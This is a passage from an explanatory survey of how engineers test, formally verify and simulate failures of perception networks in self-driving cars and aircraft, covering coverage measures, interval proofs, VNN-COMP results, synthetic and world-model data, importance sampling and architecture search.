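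Some perception failures involve only two factors. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) mentions a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly automated car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Pairwise coverage would have required a test of that combination only if engineers had listed vehicle colour and sky brightness as factors. Girard-Satabin and colleagues think a human test designer would find it hard to come up with such a case.

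Engineers therefore cannot use the NIST figures to justify pairwise testing of a network. They would first have to analyse many network failures in the same way, and the results could differ between networks.

### Choosing the conditions

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) turns combination coverage into a measure for data sets. Experts list the conditions and weight their values by importance. Engineers then choose a number k. For every set of k conditions, they ignore each image's other labels and count the images in each combination of values. This step is called projection. Full k-projection coverage requires every combination to contain at least the number of images set by its weight.

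With k = 2 and a weight of 300 for every pair, this is the 4,800-image example above. Extra sunny daytime scenes cannot make up for a shortage of other combinations. The 10,000 test images that Herd and colleagues used contained 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, far below 300. Engineers can use rules to exclude impossible combinations, such as snow falling inside a tunnel. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka find a small set of additional tests by translating the problem into integer programming, for which standard solvers exist.

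The measure depends on someone having chosen good conditions. One systematic way to find them is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry. Engineers go through the parts of a plant and combine each parameter, such as the flow in a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, such as "reverse flow", they ask what could cause it and what would happen next.

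*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied this procedure to computer vision, covering light sources, the air, the objects in the scene and the camera. For example, combining "less" with the transparency of the air identifies fog as a hazard. The paper produced a public checklist of more than 900 hazards. Engineers can search a test set for each one, then record or render images for those that are missing.

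Zendel and colleagues tested the checklist by marking hazards in two public data sets for stereo vision, in which software estimates depth from a pair of cameras. Six stereo programs did clearly worse at the hazards than on average, so the checklist does pick out difficult images for stereo vision. It may work less well for learned detectors, which can fail for reasons that have little to do with optics. If almost everyone in the training data is standing, a network may miss a wheelchair user even in perfect light. A careful team might think of wheelchair users while working through the guide words, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will.

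### Proof by propagating intervals

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, which are the brightnesses of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$h=\max(0,\,2a-b),\qquad \text{score}=h-0.4$$

The function max(0, x), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Many image networks consist largely of weighted sums and ReLUs. Suppose this network reports a pedestrian when the score is positive, and an engineer wants to know whether it reports one for every a between 0.4 and 0.6 and every b between 0.1 and 0.3.

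The engineer calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. Doubling a gives values from 0.8 to 1.2. Subtracting b gives at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. These values are all positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and h lies in [0.5, 1.1]. Subtracting 0.4 gives a score in [0.1, 0.7]. Every value in this range is positive, which proves that the network reports a pedestrian for every such pair of pixels.

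Interval propagation never gives a range that is too narrow, but it can give one that is much too wide. If we add a second neuron, g = max(0, 2a − b − 0.2), and let the score be h − g, then for the same inputs as before, both neurons are positive and the score is always 0.2. Interval propagation puts h in [0.5, 1.1] and g in [0.3, 0.9], so it bounds the score between −0.4 and 0.8. It cannot prove that the score is positive because it treats h and g as unrelated, although both depend on the same two pixels.

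In a deep network, such losses build up from layer to layer. Better tools track linear expressions in the inputs, so that shared terms such as 2a − b cancel. If the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, a tool can also split the problem into two cases and calculate tighter bounds for each. This procedure, called branch and bound, produces up to 2ⁿ cases for n such ReLUs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem. A tool may find a proof, find an input that breaks the property (a counterexample) or run out of time.

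### What to prove about an image

Most research on verifying image networks concerns local robustness. A tool takes one image x₀ and tries to prove that the classifier C gives the same answer for every slightly changed version of it:

$$C(x_0+\delta)=C(x_0)\quad\text{for all }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here δ is the change to the image, and the inequality means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. The property is easy to state because it does not require a definition of a pedestrian.

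It is computationally infeasible to prove, for every possible image, that tiny changes never alter the classifier's answer, and no useful classifier could have this property. A series of tiny changes can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road, so the classifier would have to give both pictures the same answer.

A requirement such as "detect every pedestrian" needs a description of all the images that contain one. Researchers have tried to get around this by training a second network to recognise those images, using a simulator to define them, or specifying what the whole vehicle should do.

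### A second network that describes the input

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) applies the second-network approach to a network from Audi, which computes from a camera image the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. One sensible requirement is that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels, so the researchers trained a small network on labelled examples to recognise such images. They attached this network, called an input characteriser, to neurons close to the output of the Audi network.

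The verification tool then has to analyse only the last few layers. It searches for neuron values that the characteriser classifies as a right-hand bend but for which the Audi network outputs a far-left direction. If no such values are possible, the requirement holds for every image that the characteriser classifies as a right-hand bend.

The researchers limited each neuron to the range between its lowest and highest values over the training images, which came from a section of the A9 motorway in Germany. If they had allowed every conceivable image, the tool would always have found counterexamples that no camera on a road would record, such as pictures without any texture. The ranges were often still too wide, so in some cases the researchers also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons. While the car is driving, a monitor has to check that each new image stays within these limits,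 because the proof does not apply to images outside them.

Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there, and suspected that this was due to a limitation of the network itself. For other conditions, they could not build a usable characteriser. One trained to recognise traffic in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer contained that information.

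The proof also doesn't cover inputs that the characteriser fails to recognise. If it misses 2% of right-hand bends, the Audi network might give any output on those. Engineers have to estimate that percentage from data, so the guarantee is statistical.

### A simulator as the specification

A simulator starts with a description of the scene. To draw a street, it needs parameters such as the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose including the simulator in the proof. They write s for the parameters, g for the simulator that turns them into an image and p for the perception component that tries to recover them. The requirement is

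$$\|s-p(g(s))\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }s\in S$$

The component has to recover the parameters of every scene in S, the set of scenes the simulator can draw, to within a tolerance ε. Engineers can leave out parameters that do not matter for safety, such as decoration.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried the idea on a toy problem. Their simulator is a short script that draws white one-pixel obstacles on a black square, and a small network has to raise an alarm if any obstacle is in the lower half. Z3, a general-purpose program for solving logical formulas, proved that the network never missed one. The proof took 0.04 seconds for images of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5 and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. Three other solvers returned no answer for the largest size within an hour.

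Whether the proof was worth the effort depends on which images count as possible. Girard-Satabin and colleagues count 19,650 possible samples at the largest size, which a computer could test in moments. But the constraint they describe for the solver only requires each pixel to be black or white, which allows 2⁴⁹ images. Testing all of those at a million per second would take about 18 years, while the proof took seven minutes.

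A real street simulator has thousands or millions of parameters. Girard-Satabin and colleagues had not yet translated one into formulas, and they expected this to be difficult. Even if they succeeded, the proof would cover only images the simulator can produce.

### Proofs about the whole vehicle

A lane detector does not have to be right in every frame as long as the car stays in its lane, which is an easy requirement to specify. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu et al., 2025) surveys ways to verify such requirements for the closed loop, in which a camera takes an image, a network estimates the vehicle's position, a controller steers, the vehicle moves and the camera takes the next image.

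*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for a simulated aircraft approaching a runway. The camera image has 16 by 16 black-and-white pixels and shows only the runway's two edges, as lines. Geometry determines which pixels each line crosses, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry rewrote that geometry as a network of 17,408 ReLUs per line, with weights they calculated by hand. They joined it to the trained controller, which has two layers of 128 neurons, to get a single network that turns the aircraft's position into a control command.

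The researchers then divided the possible positions, as they appear in the image, into 4,096 small regions. They analyzed the aircraft's movement to find how much the command could vary within a region while still keeping the aircraft out of a specified unsafe state. They used a standard verification tool to check whether the network stayed within that limit.

The tool needed 76 seconds per region on average, so all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days. Analysing the aircraft's movement took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each limit Santa Cruz and Shoukry tried. The analysis looked ahead only 20 steps of a tenth of a second, or two seconds in total. It also assumed constant speed, a fixed course towards the runway and a camera without noise. They acknowledge that larger images would make the method harder to apply.

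*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) leaves a realistic lane detector, LaneNet, out of its proof. LaneNet finds lane markings in 512 by 256 pixel colour images, and further software uses them to calculate the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. In the proof, a simple rule replaces both LaneNet and this software. For each true position of the car, the rule gives a set of estimates that the perception system may produce. Linear regression on simulated data determines the centre of the set, and an analysis of the steering program determines how large the set can be before the car becomes unsafe.

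A conventional program-checking tool can then prove that the car is safe whenever the estimates follow the rule. Hsieh and colleagues measure how often LaneNet follows the rule on samples, but do not prove that it always does. Agreement exceeded 90% in some conditions but was poor in other parts of the state space. Even with 90% agreement, one estimate in ten may fall outside the proof. An occasional bad estimate may do no harm if the next few are good, but the proof does not establish this.

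Mitra and colleagues call such a rule a perception contract. They explain that a network verification tool cannot prove one, because the contract refers to the car's true position and the network receives only pixels. Contracts still make testing more precise. Engineers can count how often the network's estimate of the distance to the lane centre is outside the permitted range, instead of checking whether it "detects the lane". They can also start with a wide operational design domain and narrow it until the network meets the contract. Researchers have used this procedure to find the ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which a simulated aircraft can land safely.

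Another method in the survey assumes that the network will sometimes be wrong. Engineers measure how often it mistakes one position for another and put these frequencies into a model of an aircraft taxiing. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

### The networks that tools could verify in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 25 sets of tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools competed on 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and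 bound on a graphics processor. The table gives its results on four sets of tasks.

| Networks | Weights | Time allowed | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds per task | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds per task | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained for provability | Not stated | 6 minutes per task on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |
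| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 17 minutes per task on average | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The collision-avoidance networks receive five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft and advise the pilot whether to turn. Engineers can write requirements for them directly because each input has a plain meaning. Three verification tools solved all 186 tasks. But these networks do not perform perception, since other equipment has already detected the second aircraft.

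CIFAR-100 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes. Each task is to determine whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels of one photograph change slightly. There are 100 tasks for each of two networks, so at least 27 of the 127 proofs concern the larger network, which has about 3.8 million weights. The task designers removed photographs that a simple method could verify, so the tools would probably succeed on a larger share of ordinary photographs.

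The largest networks in the table combine a generator, which turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, with a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be verified is that the estimate stays close to the input distance. This resembles the simulator approach but uses a learned generator instead. The winning tool found more counterexamples than proofs. These networks are probably easier to analyse than their size suggests because they have only five inputs.

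Detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they report several objects and their positions. The 2026 competition included tasks for a simplified version of the detector YOLOv2, with 52-by-52-pixel images and a much smaller network than the original. The property required only that at least one box keep reporting the same object with enough confidence, so a detector could satisfy it while adding any number of false alarms. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of detectors that resist small image changes, mentions earlier work that bounded the worst overlap score of a detector for single objects. It concludes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and data sets.

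Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but the results are not yet good enough for a safety function. One such classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes, was right on 83.5% of the test images. For 66.0% of the test images, a tool could prove that the classifier stayed right when every pixel value changed by up to 2 of 255 levels. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels was right on 57.2% of the images, and the tool could prove that it stayed right under those changes for 35.5%. Across six classifiers and 60,000 tasks, the tool gave no answer within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 tasks, which used about 35 days of computing time.

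A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They recorded none from Vibecheck, which came second and was written in two months with an AI coding tool. Many tools also treat calculations as exact, but computers round the results, so a real network can behave differently from what was proved when a score is very close to the threshold. Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal that tools should output proofs others can check.

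### What a proof about small pixel changes leaves out

Robustness proofs are useful against sensor noise and attackers who alter an image slightly to fool a network. They also cover far more images than any test. A CIFAR photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may change by up to two levels in either direction, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ versions.

But most changes on a road are outside that range. If the light drops by 10%, a pixel with a brightness of 200 falls to 180, ten times the permitted change. A pedestrian who takes one step to the side changes many pixels by much more. One set of tasks in the competition covers camera movement, but only over tiny distances, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

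Local robustness, like the prediction-preservation requirement of Hu and colleagues, does not require the original answer to be right. Engineers still need labels to check whether it is.

Finally, each proof covers only images close to one known image. A new image from the road will almost never be within two brightness levels of a test image at every pixel. To claim anything about new images, engineers have to treat each proof as one trial in a statistical sample. If a tool proved robustness around each of 300 independent and representative road images, the 3/n rule would give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the share of images where robustness fails.

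## Synthetic images and simulation for rare cases

Engineers who want 300 independent images of every listed condition soon run out of recordings. Advocates of synthetic data propose generating the missing images with a renderer, a simulator or a generative model.

Synthetic images and simulation are useful partly for safety reasons, since nobody can ask a child to run in front of a moving car to test a detector. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in aviation, collecting images outside normal conditions can be dangerous and heavily regulated. Waiting for dangerous events to happen by chance would take too long, as Kalra and Paddock's mileage estimates show.

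Synthetic images also come with labels. The program that draws a pedestrian already has the pedestrian's position, so it can calculate the correct bounding box even in fog so thick that human annotators would disagree about where to draw it.

The strongest argument for simulation is probably that engineers can change one factor and keep everything else fixed. In real recordings, dark coats tend to appear on winter evenings, so a high miss rate for people wearing them could come from the coats, the light or the rain. In a simulator, an engineer can render 1,000 people in light coats, then render the same people in dark coats, with the same poses and streets. If misses rise from 20 to 90, the coats caused the increase, at least in simulated images.

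### Rendered and randomised scenes

A conventional simulator starts with 3D models of streets, vehicles and people, usually made by artists. A rendering engine calculates how light from the sun and lamps reflects off their surfaces into a virtual camera. Some developers have avoided the modelling work by taking driving images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

Domain randomisation varies the textures, lighting and backgrounds of synthetic images far beyond anything on a real road, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Chigot and colleagues describe the hope that real images will then be just another variation to the network. This makes sense for training, but an engineer would learn very little from a test in which a detector failed on a purple road.

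### Reconstructed drives

Waabi, a self-driving truck company, reconstructs scenes from its own camera and lidar recordings. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. One common reconstruction technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs' positions, sizes, colours and opacity until they reproduce the recorded images. Waabi can reuse the reconstructed objects in new scenes, for example by putting a recorded cyclist in the path of a truck.

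Reconstructed scenes contain real dirt, clutter and odd parking, which artists tend to leave out. But the recordings contain no data on surfaces hidden from the sensors, such as the far side of a parked van. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports that purely reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one.

### Generative world models

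A world model is a network that learns from video how scenes look and change, and can generate scenes that nobody recorded. Waymo based its model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers control the model with driving commands, a layout of the road and its users, or a written description. Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The model can also turn a dashcam video into the readings that Waymo's sensors would have produced.

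Wayve, a British company, has developed a similar series of models. According to Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), engineers can specify the car's motion, the other road users, the environment and the road, and GAIA-2 generates matching video for several cameras. According to EVMagz, its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2. Wayve designed GAIA-3 for evaluating driving software. NVIDIA has built OmniDreams, which runs in real time, so driving software can steer through a scene while the model generates it.

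These models offer the widest range of rare scenes, but outsiders have little evidence of how accurate the scenes are. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its announcement. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model for safety-critical use.

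Generated images also have less certain labels than simulated ones. Chigot and colleagues chose a flight simulator over generative models partly because generative models do not produce labels automatically. With newer models, engineers could use the requested layout as the label, but the label will be wrong whenever the model draws something else. If an engineer requests a pedestrian beside a bus and the model leaves the pedestrian out, a detector that correctly reports nobody will be marked as having missed a pedestrian.

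### Three uses with different requirements

Developers use synthetic data to train a network, to search for its failures and to estimate its failure rate. Training requires the least accuracy from a simulator, because tests on real images will show whether the training worked. In a search, an unrealistic scene can lead engineers to investigate a failure that would never happen on a road. To estimate the failure rate, developers need the network to fail as often in each kind of simulated scene as in its real equivalent, and they need to know how often each kind of scene occurs in reality.

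Urtasun (2025) argues in *Simulator realism* that basic simulators help catch software bugs, better ones show where a system will fail, and only the most realistic can provide evidence for a safety case. She reports a realism score of 99.7% for the simulator built by Waabi, the company she runs. But the score compares a truck's paths in simulation and in reality, so it doesn't directly show whether the detector misses the same pedestrians in both.

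### Training on synthetic runways

Chigot and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, tested whether synthetic training data improves a detector that finds runways in images from an aircraft's camera. They had 1,000 real training images from 19 airports, all taken by day. They made another 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night-time images of 199 airports with the flight simulator X-Plane 12. They tested each network on 200 real daytime and 200 real night-time images from eight other airports, and scored it by average precision out of 100, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

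| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and synthetic | 66.8 | 43.4 |

Synthetic images nearly tripled the night score, although no training set contained a real runway at night. Some of the gain may have come from the greater variety of airports, since Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a network trained only on synthetic daytime images. The night score remained far below the day score, and they could measure this gap only because they had real night images for the test.

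Public runway data have also relied mainly on synthetic images. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) describes each landing view with six numbers: the distance to the runway, two angles for the aircraft's position and three for its orientation. A program chooses values within the ranges for a normal approach, and Google Earth Studio draws the view. The program also uses these numbers and the runway's coordinates to calculate where the runway's four corners should appear in the image.

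Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) found in *LARD 2.0* that the coordinates in a public runway database were usually a few metres off, enough to make a label unusable. The correct coordinates also differed between image sources. For each source, they therefore placed a virtual camera directly above the end of each runway, found the painted stripes with a detector trained on 500 images they had labelled by hand, and calculated the runway's corner positions from the stripes.

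*LARD 2.0* contains about 110,000 runway images from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector on each source and tested each detector on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on the rest, while a detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. A good score on images from the training simulator is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform even on images from other simulators. The dataset leaves out night and bad weather because some of the sources cannot render them. Another study of runway data, *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), asks engineers to justify and verify the use of synthetic images before accepting them.

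### Searching for scenes that make a detector fail

Engineers can use a simulator to look for scenes that a trained detector gets wrong. If failures are rare, testing random scenes is inefficient. An optimiser does better by using a score of how close each scene came to a failure.

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes a scenario in which a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car. The search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts running. A genetic algorithm might begin with 50 random combinations, simulate each one and record the detector's confidence that a pedestrian is present. It keeps the scenes with the lowest confidence and combines their values, perhaps taking the car's speed from one scene and the starting time from another. It also changes some values slightly at random. Over many rounds, the lowest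 confidence might fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and eventually below the detection threshold.

A search guided by confidence alone could settle on distant pedestrians who are in no danger, so researchers also score how close the pedestrian comes to the car's field of view and how fast the car is travelling at that moment. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that optimises several scores at once. It favours scenes that no other scene beats on every score, and among equally ranked scenes it prefers those that differ most from the others.

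*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) uses an evolutionary search to test the pedestrian detection and emergency braking of Baidu's Apollo driving software. This method was better than random search at finding failures, and the failures it found were more varied. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) adds a generative network that makes each simulated image look more like a photograph before the network under test receives it. This should reduce failures caused only by crude graphics, although the generative network could introduce errors of its own.

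### Describing what the failures have in common

A list of 500 failures is hard to use until someone works out what the failures have in common. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) automated this step for networks that monitor a driver's head and face.

SEDE starts with real images that a network got wrong. For each image, it calculates how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the output, then groups images with similar patterns of contributions. A genetic algorithm then looks for simulator settings that produce varied images with the same pattern. Two more searches find images that the network gets wrong and very similar ones that it gets right. Finally, a rule-learning program compares the simulator settings for the two sets of images. One of the rules predicts an error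 when the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees.

Fahmy and colleagues tested each group's rules by generating 500 new images that matched them. One network was right on 87% of random simulator images but on only 6% to 80% of the matching images, depending on the group. Across three networks, accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 groups tested than on random images. Retraining on images that matched the rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

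The method started with 31 groups of real failures. For four of them, the search found no matching simulator images. A search can only vary what the simulator's developers included, which may be why it found no failures for another group. The real images in that group showed jewellery, which the simulator could not draw.

A rule also lets engineers estimate how often drivers turn their heads past 50 degrees. The standards call this frequency the probability of exposure. Without such an estimate, engineers could not infer the failure rate on the road from even thousands of simulated failures.

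### Estimating a failure rate with importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate in simulation is to draw scenes as often as they occur in reality and count the failures. If the true failure probability is P, the typical error after N scenes, relative to P, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}}$$

Estimating a failure probability of 0.001 with a relative error of 1% requires about 10 million scenes under simple random sampling. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the same figure.

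Importance sampling needs fewer. Write p(x) for the real frequency of scene x, and let f(x) be 1 if the detector fails in that scene and 0 otherwise. Engineers choose another distribution, q(x), in which difficult scenes are common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenes drawn from q, with each failure weighted by p/q. Engineers can therefore draw N scenes from q and calculate

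$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i)$$

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 appears in fog at night, and a detector misses 20% of those pedestrians and no others. The true miss rate is 0.0002. Engineers who test 10,000 one-pedestrian scenes drawn at their real frequencies would expect two misses, with a relative error of about 71%. If they instead put half of the 10,000 pedestrians in night fog, they would expect 1,000 misses. Each miss is weighted by its real frequency divided by its sampled frequency, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0002. The relative error falls to about 3%. Sampling at real frequencies would take about 5.6 million scenes to reach the same precision.

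All of this depends on knowing how common night fog is. The same 1,000 misses give a different answer for each assumption:

| Assumed share of pedestrians in night fog | Weight of each miss | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.006 | 6 in 10,000 |

If the real share is three times the assumed one, the real miss rate is three times the estimate. Simulating more scenes would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. An error in the simulated fog can bias the estimate in the same way. If the detector misses 40% of people in real fog and 20% in simulated fog, the estimate will be half the true rate.

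The 3% error also assumes that the detector never fails in ordinary scenes. A single miss among the 5,000 ordinary pedestrians would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and double the estimate. Even with no such miss, the 3/n rule allows a miss rate of up to 0.06% in ordinary scenes, three times the estimated total. If q leaves out wheelchair users, the estimate will omit any misses of them. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that q often needs several separate peaks to cover different kinds of failure.

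Choosing a good q by hand is hard for a long drive with many road users. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) use an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts q and makes it depend on the current situation in the simulation. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) avoids choosing q by approaching the failure in stages. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on up to a fourth stage that is the failure itself, the failure probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. At each stage, the program copies the runs closest to failure and continues them with new random events. This saves a great deal of simulation, but the new events must still occur at their real frequencies.

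The choice of frequencies also matters for the runway data. *LARD 2.0* draws aircraft positions evenly across the permitted ranges, but real approaches probably stay near the middle, so a raw failure rate on those images would give too much weight to unusual approaches. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to sample data from a prescribed distribution and to check the match statistically. Engineers could estimate that distribution from the positions that aircraft broadcast in flight, and Bougacha and colleagues' software can already generate images from such recordings. A world model's scenes of an elephant or a car-sized tumbleweed can also reveal failures, but nobody knows how much weight to give them because there is no comparable record of how often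 such scenes occur.

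## Architecture search and runtime monitoring

When tests or simulations show that a detector misses people in night fog, engineers usually collect more images and retrain it. They could also change the network itself, and some want to design reliability into the component through its architecture and a monitor that runs alongside it.

### How a program searches for an architecture

An architecture is a network's arrangement of layers and connections. Training adjusts the weights but not the architecture, so someone has to choose the architecture before training. In neural architecture search, a program makes that choice by scoring many candidates. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a survey of the field, divides a search into the search space, the search strategy and the method of scoring candidates.

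The search space is the set of architectures that the program may propose. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a common one, where the network repeats a small cell with six internal connections. Each connection performs one of five operations, such as a 3-by-3 convolution or passing the data on unchanged. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but some are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct ones.

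The search strategy determines which candidates the program tries. The program can pick them at random or make small changes to the best ones so far, as in evolution. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) explains a faster strategy, which makes the choice continuous. Each connection computes a weighted mixture of all five operations, and the program adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which also trains the network. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest weight on each connection. Gambella and colleagues warn that the mixture's results can be a poor guide to the final network's.

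Choosing an architecture α is a problem with two levels, because a candidate's quality depends on its trained weights w:

$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha}\,L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big),\qquad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\,L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

The second expression describes ordinary training. The first compares the trained candidates by their loss on separate validation data, because comparing them on the training data would favour networks that had memorised it.

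Fully training every candidate takes a lot of computation, so most searches train each one only briefly, let candidates share weights, or score them quickly without any training. Such methods have become very fast. *G-ICSO-NAS* (2026) reports a search that took 0.15 GPU-days, or less than four hours on one graphics processor, and found a classifier with 2.54% error on CIFAR-10.

But a shortcut can rank candidates wrongly, especially for difficult conditions. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) tested 13 quick-to-compute scores on 200 architectures for optical computing chips. Under ideal conditions, most of the scores rose with accuracy. Under the worst hardware imperfections, nearly all fell as accuracy rose, so a search that relied on them would have favoured the worse networks. Cars do not use these chips, but engineers who search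 for robust detectors would also have to check their shortcuts under bad conditions.

### Waymo's searches

Waymo's *AutoML* (2019) describes how the company used architecture search to find networks that label each point in a lidar scan as a car, pedestrian, tree and so on. In the first search, Waymo tried hundreds of combinations of building blocks that Google researchers had found using CIFAR-10. Waymo then applied the same method to two traffic-lane tasks and put three new networks into its cars.

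Waymo then searched for entirely new architectures. Training one candidate on the full lidar task took several days, so the engineers designed a smaller version of the task that took only hours. They tried several versions before finding one on which good architectures also tended to be good at the full task. In two weeks, they explored more than 10,000 architectures. Some of the networks they found were 20–30% faster than those from the first search, with the same quality. Others had an 8–10% lower error rate at the same speed. That reduction is probably relative, in which case an error rate of 10% would fall to about 9%.

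Most networks on Waymo's cars took less than 10 milliseconds to produce a result. At 50 km/h, cutting that time by 30% shortens the distance the car travels before the result is ready by at most about 4 centimetres. The saving probably improves safety more if engineers use the time for a larger network or an additional check.

In later work at Waymo, *LidarNAS* (Liu, Leng and colleagues, 2022) evolved lidar detectors from RSN, an existing design. Each search trained 100 candidates for a tenth of the usual time, and the total compute was about 80 GPU-days.

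| Detector | Average precision, vehicles | Time per scan, vehicles | Average precision, pedestrians | Time per scan, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSN | 75.2 | 46.5 ms | 77.1 | 21.0 ms |
| Result of the search | 75.6 | 49.3 ms | 77.4 | 22.6 ms |

The separate searches for vehicles and pedestrians both added a branch that processes the scene from above. Widening RSN until it matched the new detector's accuracy on vehicles would have raised its running time to 60.8 milliseconds, so the search did find a more efficient design. A search from a weaker starting point gained 5.6 points. Still, the gains over RSN are small. The score that guided the search subtracted half a point for every millisecond, and RSN would beat the new vehicle detector by that formula on the final figures, although the final timings came from unusually crowded scenes. The score also used average precision, which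 does not measure how dangerous a miss is.

### Searching for robustness

Architecture search can optimise more than accuracy and speed. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) used an evolutionary search to look for classifiers that resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to cause an error. The search scored each candidate on both ordinary and attacked CIFAR-10 images. No candidate was trained on attacked images, so any resistance had to come from the architecture or the ordinary training.

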